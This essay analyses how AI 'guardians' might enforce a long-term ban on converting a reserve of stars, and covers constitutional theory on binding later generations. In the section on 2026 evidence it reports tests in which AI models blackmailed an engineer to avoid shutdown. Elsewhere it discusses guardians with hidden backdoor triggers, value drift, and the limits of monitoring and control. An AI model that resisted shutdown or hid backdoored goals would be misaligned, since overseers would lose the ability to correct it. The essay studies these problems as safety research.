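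The Eudaimonians would need a lot of self-control, since they would have to expand as aggressively as the Locusts, use up some resources on the way, and then stop. A converting faction could follow the same strategy and might reach some galaxies first.

Probes that wait for orders also create another way to lose the reserve. The probes MacAskill describes would build an industrial base on arrival, then an array of radio telescopes to listen for further instructions. A faction that captured the transmitter, or learned to imitate its signals, could order every station in the reserve to begin conversion.

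## Enforcement by AI systems

If a station obeys any order with the right signature, a faction that learns to forge the signature can make it convert its star. A station run by an enforcer AI could refuse such an order if the AI understood what the reserve was for. Enforcer AIs might also help with the commitment problem, since people who distrust one another's successors could build one to hold those successors to an agreement.

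Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the most detailed design in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that institutions run by such systems could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. One of their examples, a permanent ban on certain weapons, works much like a ban on conversion, though they don't discuss reserves.

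### Keeping the rule in minds

A written rule can't settle questions its writers never thought of. For example, we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by a new technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would therefore store minds as well as texts. These minds could be emulations (working copies of human brains run on computers) or new AI systems that had discussed difficult cases at length with the founders.

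When an unclear case came up, the guardians would start a fresh copy of a stored judge, brief it, and ask for a ruling. If a lawyer for a faction that wanted to convert the reserve argued that a trillion copies of one contented gardener count as ordinary life under the charter, the judge could reply that it had discussed this trick with the people who wrote the charter.

A newly started AI judge has had no time to drift, but whoever briefs it can influence its ruling. The design therefore has many copies of the judge hear the evidence and arguments in different orders and then compare their conclusions. If the ruling depends on the order, the guardians know that something is wrong.

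### Loyal systems with enough power

Other systems have to carry out the rulings, and their goals have to lead them to do so. Getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend is the alignment problem, which nobody has solved. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a long-lived institution needs to solve only an easier version of it. Its systems could be about as capable as humans, not far more capable. The institution could ban less trustworthy AI, so its own systems wouldn't have to compete with it and their makers could use very slow and expensive methods. The systems' values could also be slightly wrong. A system enforcing a weapons ban may misjudge some unusual cases and still stop every flagrant violation.

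In the design, the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance and has AI systems do every essential job, so no strike or mutiny can bring it down. It could assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. The authors doubt that the institution would need to go this far, since it would mainly have to stop people from building extremely destructive weapons or leaving for parts of space it didn't yet control.

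Two of these assumptions fit a reserve badly. If its inhabitants are digital people, giving each of them a watcher of similar size would double the computing the reserve must support. More seriously, the guardians of a reserve may not dominate anyone. A faction that owns most of the universe can build the most capable AI it knows how to build, and guardians who rely on slower, safer systems could lose to it. The guardians need either an enforcer with power over everyone or an agreement that also binds the faction's own AI systems.

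### Why copying errors are a manageable problem

Keeping copies of the judges in many places protects them from accidents. If an earthquake or an asteroid destroys one copy, the guardians make another. Only a deliberate attack or a disaster that struck everywhere at once could destroy them all.

A stray particle might change one digit in a stored mind without anybody noticing. Error-correcting codes can make the chance of an uncorrected error in stored data as small as anyone likes with only a fixed proportion of extra storage, provided the data is encoded in long enough blocks. Computation is harder to protect because each step uses the results of earlier ones, so errors can accumulate.

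The simplest remedy is to run every step on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common answer. Suppose each piece gets a step wrong with probability *ε*, independently of the others, and *n* of them vote. The chance that the majority is wrong is at most *aⁿ*, where *a* = 2√(*ε*(1 − *ε*)), which is less than 1 as long as *ε* is below one half. Over *w* steps, the chance of even one wrong majority is at most *waⁿ*. To keep it below a limit *δ*, it is enough that

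*n* ≥ log(*w*/*δ*) / log(1/*a*).

Each extra voter multiplies the reliability instead of adding to it, so the hardware needed for each step grows only with log *w*, where *w* is the number of steps. The total work grows with *w* log *w*.

For example, if hardware made a mistake once in every thousand steps, which is far worse than real hardware, a majority of three voters would be wrong about 3 times in a million, and a majority of five about once in 100 million. Each further pair of voters would make an error another 250 to 300 times less likely. For a 99% chance of no error, a computation of 10²⁰ steps would need 17 voters, and one of 10⁴⁰ steps would need 35. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out a scheme of this kind that also allows for mistakes in the voting hardware.

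All of this assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a computer damages every voter inside it, and a software bug gives every voter the same wrong answer. Error correction also guarantees only that a computer runs its program correctly, so a guardian could process an argument for conversion without error and still be persuaded by it.

### Checking guardians against their originals

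Guardians have to learn about the world to do their job, and learning may change their goals. If an AI system stored its goals separately from everything else it knew, new facts might not change them. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and the same may be true of an AI system's goals.

In this design, the institution resets AI systems to a well-tested state as often as their work allows. If a system needs long experience, less experienced copies supervise it and can block any catastrophic action. Testers also put copies through simulated emergencies and may be able to read the copies' intentions directly from their internal computations.

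An AI guardian might negotiate with a converting faction for a thousand years and then propose giving the faction part of the reserve. Its supervisors could restore the copy they saved before the talks began and give it a short, accurate summary of the plan. If the old copy is sure that the plan breaks a rule it never wanted broken, the supervisors would have good reason to suspect that the guardian's values have drifted.

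A guardian that had learned something true and important might also fail a test for drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that their methods can block changes that come from reflection as well as changes nobody wants. An institution that feared drift enough could use simple AI systems to recognize troublesome arguments and keep everybody else from hearing them, or could halt philosophy altogether. This would protect a reserve very well, but the founders of a held reserve wanted time for somebody to find out whether conversion was right. One possible solution is to make the systems that keep intruders away almost impossible to persuade, while leaving the people entitled to change those systems' instructions free to consider new arguments.

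Constantly resetting and testing human minds would be terrible, and AI systems may matter morally too. The authors suggest that an institution that treats AI systems this way could be a moral catastrophe, though they think it may be possible to design systems that such treatment wouldn't harm. Founders who set up a reserve because they might be wrong about which minds matter would need to consider this question.

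Testing gives AI guardians one large advantage over human ones. A billion-year reserve needs guardians whose chance of failing is about 1 in 10 billion per year, and nobody could watch a parliament long enough to confirm such a low rate. Testers could, however, run 3 million copies of a software guardian through 10,000 simulated years each. If none failed, they could use a standard statistical rule to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below about that level.

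That figure would apply only to situations like the simulated ones. A guardian could behave perfectly in every test but betray its mission when it saw the prime factors of a particular enormous number. It could recognize the factors by multiplying them, but testers who couldn't factor the number couldn't trigger the betrayal in a test. A faction that helped build the guardian could have planted such a trigger. The design tries to address this by supervising guardians closely whenever they meet something unprecedented and by looking inside them for the hidden rule.

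Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid. They are less certain about aligning the AI systems and keeping them aligned. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because a civilization could achieve that by stagnating. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They also think the arguments fairly robustly support at least a 20% chance of this. These estimates concern whether such stability is feasible, not whether anyone will achieve it.

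### Treaties that the armies themselves enforce

MacAskill adapted this design for a dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent. The power would align an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and build every military and police system to obey it and refer disputes to that AGI. It would also store copies of the AGI widely and reload the original to check on the others. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he compares this last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court.

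Two rivals could do much the same with a treaty, but they would also need a way to verify that every military and police AI on both sides was loyal to it. MacAskill thinks this verification should be possible in principle if people learn to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly suggests that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems around a compromise and give them enough military power to enforce it.

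Enforcement by AI systems would address the problem Fearon and Powell identified, in which a growing power can't credibly promise not to demand more later. If the AI systems controlling a faction's warships refused to enter the reserve, it wouldn't matter how many warships the faction had. AI enforcement would also remove the delay that makes bargains between galaxies so hard to sustain, because the enforcing systems would already be wherever somebody might break the agreement.

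The treaty's weak point is that it allows no exceptions. One hidden factory making disloyal self-replicating probes could be enough to break it, so inspectors would have to keep looking for such factories forever. The two sides also have to sign before either is strong enough to act without the other's consent.

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, the alignment researcher Eric Neyman (2025) describes a nearer-term version, in which the United States and China end a dangerous race by jointly building a superintelligent AI that does little except keep the peace. They would first agree on a document setting out its duties. Each side would then watch the training closely enough to be sure the AI was following the document and nobody had built in a secret way to control it. If they couldn't trust a single system, each country might build its own, with the Chinese one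 overseeing the United States and its allies and the American one overseeing everybody else. Neyman admits that this leaves open what happens when the two disagree.

One of the duties Neyman lists for the AI is to stop anyone from claiming parts of space now and sending out probes to enforce the claims. He compares such claims to an imagined treaty of 1700 in which England let the other major powers have all of Canada in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way. Nobody would respect that treaty today, partly because the signatories would have had no idea what they were giving up. This duty comes close to creating a reserve, because nearly the whole universe would be held until people agreed on how to release parts of it.

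One reader doubted that AI would add much. Countries could already make strong commitments by threatening nuclear retaliation against violators, and could already appoint impartial human judges. They seldom do either, perhaps because they don't know what they want to commit to. The reader thought that an enforcer which never abused its powers might matter more, such as one that used its surveillance only for the agreed purpose. Another reader pointed out that war is currently the last resort when countries can't agree, so if an AI bans war, a lot depends on what replaces it. A treaty protecting a reserve would also have to specify what happens when talks fail. If the reserve stays shut by default, its supporters can simply wait, whereas a rule that protection lapses unless everyone renews it would let those who want to convert the reserve wait instead.

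### A nightwatchman on every probe

Treaties between neighbors don't help much once people have spread across a galaxy. Kevin Kohler, cited by Forethought, observes that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. Even at the speed of light, a message to the nearest star would take more than four years.

Forethought's nightwatchman proposal, published in August 2026, would put an enforcer in every settled star system. It develops an idea mentioned in passing in the space supplement to *AI 2040*. Every probe that left the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent guardian. The guardian would remain more powerful than anyone else in the new colony, and no probe could leave the colony without a copy of it. The first guardians would have to leave with the first dangerous probes, because guardians sent later might never catch up.

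The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and property. Forethought's guardians would enforce a short universal code: respect property, don't destroy the universe, and don't create astronomical amounts of suffering. They would watch industrial growth and the construction of new superintelligences, and they or a trusted delegate would probably need to inspect how people used computers. They could also enforce contracts between distant parties and perhaps collect taxes.

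This code would allow a colony to turn its own star into hedonium, matter arranged to produce bliss, because the colony would be using its own property and creating no suffering. The guardians would protect an owned reserve from outsiders, but not from an owner who later decided to convert it. To bind the owners, the founders would need to add another prohibition to the code or write a contract that named the guardians as its enforcers.

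Forethought wants the guardians to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, across all colonies and the whole future, is far below one. If all 20 billion galaxies within reach had 100 billion stars each, every guardian's chance of ever failing would have to be far below 1 in 10²¹. The standard is this strict because one rogue colony might be able to destroy everything. A reserve, by contrast, can survive some failures if they don't spread.

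How far a failure spreads depends on *r*, the average number of other star systems that each captured system goes on to capture. If *r* is below 1, each original failure leads to the loss of 1/(1 − *r*) systems on average, which is two if *r* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, a single failure could spread through the entire reserve. Suppose a reserve has 100 billion stars, each guardian has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing each year, and *r* is 0.5. The reserve then loses about 200 systems a year, or 0.2% of the total after a million years. After a billion years, only about a seventh of it is left if nobody has retaken any systems. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, *r* would stay low, but a bug shared by all the guardians could expose every system to capture at once.

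The guardians would also accept updates. If people voted to add a prohibition, or discovered a new way to destroy the universe, each guardian would change its instructions when the news arrived. But updates travel no faster than light, so a reversal can never catch up with the message it reverses. If the authorities voted to permit conversion and changed their minds a century later, every guardian in the galaxy would allow conversion for a hundred years, and nobody could undo what a faction built in that time. To prevent this, guardians could obey stricter rules at once but wait, say, 10,000 years before obeying looser ones. Any reversal sent within that time would then arrive before the guardians had opened anything.

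The proposal includes several objections to its own plan. Adopting it would be a lock-in event. If the guardians' code covers too much and is hard to change, it could stop moral progress. If it covers too little, rogue actors will find ways around it, and if it is easy to change, they will alter it. Guardians built to one design would share any flaw in it, but using varied designs makes it more likely that at least some are flawed. The surveillance would also be extensive, possibly covering every large industrial site in every system, and some people think living under it would make the future worse even if the guardians behaved well.

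In reply, Forethought suggests keeping enforcement narrow and letting colonies govern themselves in every other way. The guardians might also switch themselves off once the expansion of space had isolated the galaxies from one another, since a disaster in one could no longer reach the rest. Such a shutdown would not suit a reserve, because its own inhabitants could still convert it after outsiders could no longer interfere.

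The authors say they would probably oppose the whole idea without strong guarantees that guardians would enforce only the narrow code. A ban on conversion makes such guarantees harder to give. An explosion or a departing spacecraft is fairly easy to recognize, but a guardian of an inhabited reserve would have to decide which happy minds its residents may run.

### What the enforcer should look for

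Hedonium and ordinary digital life may look alike from outside, so a guardian would have to inspect the software and would need a rule for interpreting what it saw.

The rule could forbid attempts to mass-produce nearly identical mental states because some theory rates them highly, whether or not the machines involved feel anything. This would work better than a ban on hedonium, meaning machines that feel nothing but pleasure, because enforcing that ban would depend on knowing which machines are conscious, a question the founders couldn't answer. A faction could insist that its machines weren't conscious and so weren't hedonium, and a guardian that held the wrong theory of consciousness might agree.

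The guardian could look for the shortcuts that Bostrom described, such as minds without memory or language. But a faction that knew what the guardian was looking for could disguise the minds it made. It might give each blissful mind a short diary and a picture of a garden, which would take only a little extra computing.

False alarms would also be common, even with a good test. Suppose ten out of a million digital communities are secretly building hedonium, and the test is right 99% of the time. It would probably flag all ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 innocent communities, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct. An enforcer that shut down every flagged community would do far more harm than the ten building hedonium. It should send inspectors to flagged communities instead.

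Limits on quantity would be much easier to enforce. The charter could bar anyone from using more than 1% of any star's output or dismantling more than 1% of the matter around it, and an inspector could check both limits without knowing anything about consciousness. Computers turn the energy they use into heat, so a star that powers a vast amount of computing gives off less visible light and more infrared.

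A 1% limit would leave plenty of room for ordinary life. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 1% of the Sun's output could support nearly 2 × 10²³ digital people at that rate, more than 20 trillion times the number of people alive today. Even if the guardian completely failed to tell hedonium from ordinary life, a faction could convert only 1% of the reserve. The guardian would need to examine people's minds only within that 1%, and could do so slowly and with much more respect for their privacy.

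### A community that edits itself towards bliss

The hardest cases may involve no faction. Suppose ten million digital people live around a star in an inhabited reserve. They edit their minds to cure depression, then to remove chronic pain, and later boredom and grief. Each edit converts 5% of their remaining non-bliss time into bliss. Nearly everyone votes for each edit, and nobody plans to make hedonium.

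Half of the original variety in their days is gone after 14 edits, and 99% is gone after 90. A guardian would never see a large change if it compared each generation only with the one before. It would eventually notice the loss if it compared them with their ancestors instead, but it might then also have objected to good changes, such as curing depression.

For a long time there seems to be no good reason to interfere. The residents use no more matter or energy than before, a reserve is supposed to let people live as they choose, and a rule against being too happy would be absurd.

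Then the residents begin to drop memory and language, which they no longer use. Each mind now needs only a thousandth of the computing power it did before, so the residents fill the spare capacity with copies of themselves. The same machines now run ten billion tiny, identical, blissful minds. By most definitions this is hedonium, and the community created it without exceeding its energy limit.

A guardian can find a point at which to intervene without deciding how much happiness is too much. MacAskill warns that people may one day choose preferences that include a desire to keep them, such as wanting to obey a religious teacher and wanting to keep wanting that. Residents close off a choice that earlier edits to their minds left open if they make themselves unable to want anything but bliss, or unable to understand a question about whether to continue. Filling the computers with copies is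 a different kind of change, because the new minds never agreed to any of this.

A stored judge could help, but its answer might depend on how the case was described. It might approve of "a settlement that abolished suffering" but be appalled if the same settlement were described as "ten billion minds that remember nothing". *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that when judges can't agree, a cautious institution should choose an option that is clearly not catastrophic, even if it isn't the best. Here, that could mean letting the residents be as happy as they liked while forbidding the mass copying and any edit they couldn't reverse. Storing a complete record of each person beforehand could keep edits reversible, and would take up very little of the reserve.

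This still prevents adults from doing something they sincerely want to do to themselves. The restriction would be easier to defend if they were free to leave. If the reserve is surrounded by hedonium, people who want permanent bliss have an obvious place to go.

### How AI systems measured up in 2026

Nobody has built an institution like this, so the available evidence comes from much weaker AI systems that companies trained for other purposes. This evidence is mainly relevant to the step that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman found least certain.

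A guardian would face situations its makers never imagined, so its values would have to hold up outside its training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this problem with Anthropic's AI models. Their tests put a model in a fictional dilemma, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer about to shut it down. Training on very similar dilemmas improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehavior on separate audits. Teaching the model to explain why some actions are better than others worked better, as did training it on documents about its intended principles and on stories about AIs that behaved well.

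That mildly supports entrusting a rule to guardians who understand its purpose, rather than drilling them on a list of forbidden acts. But the size of the improvement varied. Kutasov and colleagues almost eliminated misbehavior in the test dilemmas by training a model to advise people facing ethical problems, whereas training on documents and stories cut the blackmail rate only from 65% to 19%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could go through identical alignment training and come out with different values, depending on which description of their intended behavior they had studied earlier. Rivals who built a treaty enforcer together would therefore have to monitor all of its training, because they couldn't infer its values from the final stage alone.

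Founders would also want to see what their guardians were thinking. Developers can currently learn a good deal from the reasoning that AI models write out as they work, but OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that this will get harder as models become more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reached a similar conclusion in December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

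These results don't refute the case for AI enforcement. Companies were building useful products under competitive pressure, whereas founders could spend centuries developing guardians and choose the most transparent design even if it was slow. *AGI and Lock-in* rates it more likely than not that an institution willing to make sacrifices for transparency could eventually get it. But a reserve's guardians might be unable to make those sacrifices if they faced a faction with faster and less transparent AI. In 2026, at least, AI was becoming more capable and less transparent.

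Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software will eventually make guardians almost perfectly reliable. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Computers can now check proofs millions of lines long, so the length of a proof about a complicated guardian may not be a serious obstacle.

A proof requires a precise statement. Programmers could state formally that a station will never release its construction machinery without five valid signatures, or never let measured power use exceed 1% of a star's output. To prove that it will never permit conversion, they would first need a mathematical definition of conversion, and would then have to show that what the guardian had learned matched that definition. A proof also can't show that the station's sensor readings are accurate.

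Founders could therefore have verified software enforce the limits on matter, energy and signatures, and have the learned judges decide only what people may do within those limits. If a faction fooled or corrupted a judge, that judge could give away the 1% in use but would have no authority over the other 99%.

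## Keeping the reserve open to legitimate revision

Suppose a reserve's stations release their construction machinery only when they receive five valid signatures. In one future, people study consciousness for 100,000 years, establish that hedonium does feel wonderful, and vote by a large majority to open the reserve. In another, a faction that wants to convert the reserve spends that time rewriting schoolbooks and designing voters who favor conversion, and wins by the same margin. The stations receive five valid signatures in both cases, so a lock strong enough to stop the second majority would also stop the first, unless it also depends on something besides the vote that distinguishes the two.

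Founders who want a very strong lock also have to explain what gives them the right to fit one.

### Whether the dead may bind the living

Jefferson thought no generation had the right to bind later ones. In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, he called it self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something that somebody else owns and take what it yields, such as the fruit of an orchard. Jefferson used a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon to calculate how long a law could fairly last. Half of all living adults would be dead in 18 years and eight months, so he concluded that every constitution and law expires after 19 years.

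That figure depends on how long people live. If each person had a one-in-a-million chance of dying in any year, half the founders' generation would still be alive after about 690,000 years. Under Jefferson's rule, their charter could bind everybody until then.

Jefferson's principle that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living also counts against conversion. He objected to long-term debt because it would let a man "eat up the usufruct of the lands for several generations to come". On this view, the living may use the reserve's starlight but not dismantle its stars, because a generation that converted the reserve would leave its successors nothing to use.

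In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, Madison argued that nature gives the living a title only to the earth in its natural state, and that people who enjoy the improvements made by the dead owe something in return. One of his examples was a debt that a country takes on to repel a conquest, because repelling it also protects people born long afterwards.

This argument is awkward for founders who left their reserve in its natural state. Their best answer is that they used resources to defend it from people who would have used it up. Later generations may owe them something for that, but probably not permanent obedience.

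Madison also thought that people tacitly consent to a law if they live under it without objecting. But silence is evidence of consent to the reserve only if people are free to campaign against it, so it would mean little if the reserve's guardians suppressed arguments for conversion.

Lawyers call a person's control over property after death the "dead hand", and many legal systems limit it. Under the traditional English rule against perpetuities, a donor could postpone a gift only until 21 years after the death of somebody already living. Charities can last forever, but under the doctrine of *cy-près*, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", a judge can redirect a charitable gift to a similar purpose if the original one has become impossible or impractical. Francis Jackson of Boston left $10,000 to stir up public feeling against slavery. By the time Massachusetts's highest court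 decided the case in 1867, the country had abolished slavery, so the court directed the money to educating freed slaves.

Judges are much less willing to redirect a gift on the grounds that the money would do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth roughly $10 million for charitable purposes in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the United States. The fund grew to several hundred million dollars, and the foundation in charge asked a California court to let it spend some of the money in poorer places nearby. The court refused in 1986.

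A court that treated a reserve like these gifts might redraw its boundary after a star burned out, but it wouldn't open the reserve just because hedonium seemed a better use. It might do so if the charter said the reserve was meant to give people time to find out whether conversion was right, because once they found out, that purpose would be complete and keeping the reserve shut would frustrate it. Founders of a held reserve should therefore write down their reasons as well as their rules.

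### Ulysses and his crew

Defenders of binding rules often cite Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens but knew their song would lure him to his death. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. In 1979, the social theorist Jon Elster made the story a standard example of self-binding. A civilization that expected conversion to become tempting might likewise adopt binding rules before the temptation arose.

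Elster later came to doubt that the story of self-binding fits politics. No group in a society has a natural claim to represent its calm and rational side, and the people who write a constitution may be binding others while leaving themselves free. Elster (2009), in *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, asks whether a legislature that writes a constitution is binding itself or others.

His book *Ulysses Unbound* (2009) quotes an older example from the philosopher Spinoza, who pointed out that the kings of ancient Persia could not repeal an established law. Spinoza cites the Book of Daniel, in which the king's officials persuade him to sign a law against praying to anyone but him, and then catch Daniel praying to God. The king spends the rest of the day looking for a way to save Daniel, fails, and sends him to the lions. Because the king could not repeal the law, the officials had to persuade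 him only once.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that a later majority which disagrees with the founders is not like Ulysses, driven mad by the Sirens' singing. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) sets out his reasons. Panics pass quickly, so a delay before the vote would deal with them. But thoughtful people can disagree in good faith for generations, and there is no reason to treat the earlier majority's opinion as the community's true view. Ulysses's crew also had exact orders, whereas judges applying an abstract principle must use their own judgment.

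Waldron also argues that voting for a constitutional right doesn't make it democratic, since people could vote for something undemocratic, such as a dictatorship. González-Ricoy's *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (2013) defends self-binding against this criticism by setting out what else such a right would need to be democratic.

Kis accepts that politics differs from the story in both of the ways Waldron describes, but thinks a community can still have good reason to bind itself. Even if everybody stays sane, some procedures are more likely than others to reach the right answer, so people can sensibly commit to a better one and rule out worse ones. He adds that Waldron's objections would count equally against elected parliaments, which Waldron supports, because their members are few, use their own judgment and sometimes disagree with most voters.

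The political theorist Stephen Holmes defends constitutional limits differently. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, he asks how a nation that rests on consent can commit itself to an agreement that is deliberately hard to change. He answers that some rules make collective decisions possible, much as grammar makes speech possible. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* points out that Ulysses was already a captain with an obedient crew when he ordered them to tie him to the mast. A people needs rules about who speaks for it before anyone can give such an order on its behalf.

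Kis and Holmes give the founders good grounds for controlling how later generations decide whether to convert the reserve, but a ban on conversion needs a further argument. The founders can reasonably insist on long debates, independent inquiries and repeated votes, which should improve the decision whichever way it goes.

### A choice that nobody can undo

The best argument for a ban on conversion is that it leaves the choice to later generations. They can still convert the reserve if they learn that conversion is right, but no one can restore it after converting it, even if they learn that conversion was wrong.

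This matters because democracies learn largely by correcting mistakes. *Liberalism Forever* argues that voters can do this without knowing the best policy in advance, as long as they notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. A mistaken conversion couldn't be corrected this way, because hedonium can't notice the mistake and any voters left elsewhere couldn't reverse it.

One objection to waiting is that it wastes resources if conversion is right. For a reserve inside a single galaxy, the main loss is the fuel that stars burn, which is about 3% of the supply per billion years. At that rate, stars would burn about three parts in 10 million during 10,000 years of debate. That loss is small unless conversion is worth vastly more than the alternatives.

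A more serious reply is that later generations may make worse decisions. The first calculation about waiting assumed that a civilization that waits will learn the right answer. Suppose instead that it decides correctly with probability *g*, that a mistake in either direction is worth nothing, and that the stakes are equal. If waiting loses a fraction *c* of the value, it is worth *g*(1 − *c*), while converting now is worth *p*, the probability that conversion is right. A civilization that is 50% sure conversion is right should wait if waiting loses little value and its successors will be somewhat better than a coin toss, while one that is 90% sure should wait only if its successors will be right more than 90% of the time.

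A faction that wants to convert the reserve could use this reasoning to justify acting before its descendants lose interest, and the guardians could use it to justify a permanent ban before their descendants are corrupted. Both groups would be claiming that the present generation is wiser than all later ones, which they have no way to check.

A permanent ban on converting the reserve would also be an irreversible choice, so the argument against such choices supports only a temporary ban. A temporary ban could still become permanent by accident, because some doubt will probably always remain and somebody can always argue that we would lose almost nothing by studying the question for another century. The decision to keep waiting should depend on whether anyone is still learning. If 10,000 years of study have changed nobody's mind, another 10,000 probably won't either, and even a tiny loss from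 waiting is then a reason to decide.

Converting an inhabited reserve gets harder to justify over time. After a million years of settlement, it could mean evicting or killing trillions of people. The founders could warn every settler that the tenancy might end, but the settlers' descendants would never have agreed to that. Founders who want to keep conversion possible should probably leave most of the reserve empty.

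Some writers on the far future have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would settle its deepest moral questions before doing anything irreversible. *Liberalism Forever* objects that ordinary economic growth would transform the world in the meantime. At 3% a year, the economy would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years, so somebody would have to hold growth back. A small reserve mostly avoids this problem because people outside it can build and settle as they like, but a reserve of seven eighths of everything would interfere with them far more.

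### What should expire

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set period unless people reauthorize them. He thinks this is especially appropriate when nobody yet has the wisdom to decide well, and gives the use of space resources as an example.

MacAskill cites as a precedent Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave an American company, Comsat, about 61% of the system. Negotiations for definitive agreements began in 1969, and these came into force in 1973. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join.

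But all of Intelsat's members wanted working satellites, so each would have suffered if the negotiations had failed. If a reserve lost its protection whenever negotiations failed, a faction seeking to convert the reserve would want them to fail.

Jefferson and Madison disagreed about whether laws should expire unless renewed. Jefferson preferred expiry to repeal because factions and bribery can stop a legislature from repealing a law that most people want gone. Madison saw that similar obstacles could stop a legislature from renewing a law that people needed. He also expected regular deadlines to create "pernicious factions" and violent struggles over property, which would lose value as each deadline approached. Guardians of a reserve might likewise stop repairing their stations near the end of a term, while a faction that wanted to convert the reserve moved its machinery up to the boundary.

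Founders could avoid much of this by letting the charter's terms expire while the reserve stays closed. Every 500 years, say, the charter would require a new assembly to write new terms, and the assembly would be free to keep the reserve, shrink it or open it. Until the assembly agreed on new terms, nobody could convert anything. Intelsat's interim agreements similarly stayed in force while their replacements were negotiated. A deadlock would leave the dead in charge, as Jefferson might complain, but the alternative is to let whoever causes the deadlock use up matter and energy that nobody can restore.

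MacAskill mentions that a term could last for a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years. This has some appeal because digital people might think so fast that 20 calendar years would give them millennia to debate. But a faction could end the term early by running more computers. If a term ended once people had done as much thinking as 10 billion humans would do in 1,000 years, the nearly 2 × 10²³ digital people that one percent of the Sun's output could support would finish it in under two milliseconds. Requiring both a minimum amount of thought and a minimum number of calendar years would be safer.

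A rule could also depend on events. MacAskill suggests restrictions on space that take effect only when AI has begun rapidly improving itself, or when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A reserve's charter could similarly forbid any vote on conversion until several independent laboratories agreed on which systems in a test set were conscious. The founders would have to choose the condition carefully, because one that nobody could meet would permanently ban conversion.

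### Waiting, instalments and named deciders

Waldron had a waiting period in mind as the remedy for panics. If a vote to open the reserve took effect only after 1,000 years, a frightened or briefly captured majority would have time to reverse it. The wait would not stop a faction that still controlled the vote 1,000 years later.

The space supplement to *AI 2040* considers releasing resources in instalments, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. If each later date is ten times as far away as the one before, the last 10% would be released in 10 billion years.

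If a faction has an independent 20% chance of controlling each of ten equal instalments, it gets a fifth of the reserve on average, the same as if a single vote decided everything. But its chance of getting the whole reserve falls from one in five to about one in ten million, and its chance of getting at least half is only about 3%. People could also learn from the early releases. If a faction converted the first tenth and nobody found evidence that the result felt anything, voters would have good reason to keep the other nine.

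If the reserve were released in instalments, whoever got the first would be richer and stronger when people decided about the second. A fixed schedule would also release everything eventually, whether or not anyone had learned anything. It would be better to let people choose on each scheduled date whether to release a tenth of the reserve, and to keep it shut if they declined.

A critic of *AI 2040* proposed allocating space in stages, by distance. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell to some later competition or civic process. If matter were spread evenly through space, the second region would hold seven times as much as the first and the tenth would hold 271 times as much, so nearly everything would stay undecided at first. People could fix the problems they found in one round before starting the next.

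Another approach is to name the people who may change the rules. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution whose values can change only through certain people's decisions. The founders could, for example, tell their enforcers to obey a council of 1,000 residents chosen by lot and ignore everybody else. If the enforcers worked as intended, neither a military coup nor gradual drift among the guardians could open the reserve. A faction that wanted to open it would then try to capture the council.

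| Design | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | All conversion, even if it is right | No revision at all |
| Protection that ends unless people renew it | Permanent rule by the founders | A faction that can block one renewal |
| Terms that expire while the reserve stays shut | Gains from causing a deadlock | A faction that controls the new assembly |
| Waiting period | Panics and short-lived coups | A faction that outlasts the wait |
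| Instalments | Losing everything in one decision | Losing a share at each captured decision |
| Changes only by named people | Coups and drift among the guardians | Whatever a faction can get those people to approve |

### Five votes, a century apart

Repeated votes combine a waiting period with several opportunities to refuse. Suppose opening the reserve takes five approvals, each a century apart, and a faction with a bad case can win a vote only by capturing it. If the faction has an independent 20% chance of capturing each vote, it captures all five with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. A sound case with an independent 90% chance of winning each vote wins all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

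A rule that rejects a sound case about two times in five is rather harsh. Allowing one or two defeats would let more sound cases through but make the reserve somewhat less secure.

| Approvals needed | Faction succeeds | Sound case succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 59% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 92% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 99% |
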